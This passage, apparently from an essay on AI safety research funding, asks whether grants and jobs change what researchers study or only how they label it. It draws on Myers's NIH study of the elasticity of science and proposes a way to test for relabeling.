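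Direct grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, probably explain only a small part of the growth. Authors thanked it in only about 5% of the safety papers at the three large machine-learning conferences. That is a minimum for its influence, since some authors forget to thank a funder and others change their abstracts in the hope of a grant they never receive. But even if it had funded three times as many papers, more than four fifths would have received no money from it.

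Attracting students may matter more, because a professor needs them every year, but the main evidence is that one professor's applicants were enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability. The label may also change the research if students attracted by it insist on doing the work it describes.

The influence of jobs is harder to assess. Safety papers have far more authors than there were technical safety jobs in the 2025 workforce estimate, so most authors could not have held one, though many may have wanted to. No survey seems to have asked whether they chose their topic, or only their wording, with an employer in mind.

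### The price of changing topic

Research on medical funding offers a way to tell whether research changed or only its label. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites grant applications on subjects it chooses. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. According to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Myers compared applicants' earlier work with the aims of each invitation, using records from 2002 to 2009. Scientists whose research already fits can apply without changing it much, while others have to decide whether the grant is worth a change of direction.

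Myers found that even a small change of topic was expensive. In the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the price of a change of one standard deviation at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Those figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year. In the published abstract, Myers left out the $1 million and wrote only that the change takes a substantial amount of funding.

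The dollar figure doesn't apply directly to AI safety, because a biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and years of training, whereas a robustness researcher can download a language model and attack it the same afternoon. The reasoning still applies. Rewriting an introduction takes almost no effort in either field, so a small reward is more likely to change how research is described than the research itself. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop offered $50,000 for explanations of how papers related to existential risk, and a share of that would rarely pay for a new line of research.

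Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset their extra cost. A safety funder might likewise get good work from robustness researchers who hardly have to change topic. Relabeling could then be useful if it brings skilled people to a problem their existing methods can help solve.

A funder of safety research could adapt Myers's comparison to test for relabeling. It would score how closely each applicant's papers resemble its call for proposals, from 0 to 1, before the grant and three years after it. It would score the abstract and introduction, where researchers state their purpose, separately from the experiments. If the scores for a lab's abstracts and introductions rise from 0.2 to 0.6 while those for its experiments rise only from 0.2 to 0.25, the lab has mostly changed how it describes its work. If both reach 0.6, the research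 has changed too.

The funder would also need to follow applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Almost everyone in machine learning has moved toward language models, so the funded labs' experiments would probably have moved closer to the topics in the call for proposals even without the grant. If the rejected labs' experiments moved just as far, the grants changed little. Rejected labs that continued the same experiments but dropped the word "safety" had probably used it to try to win the grant.
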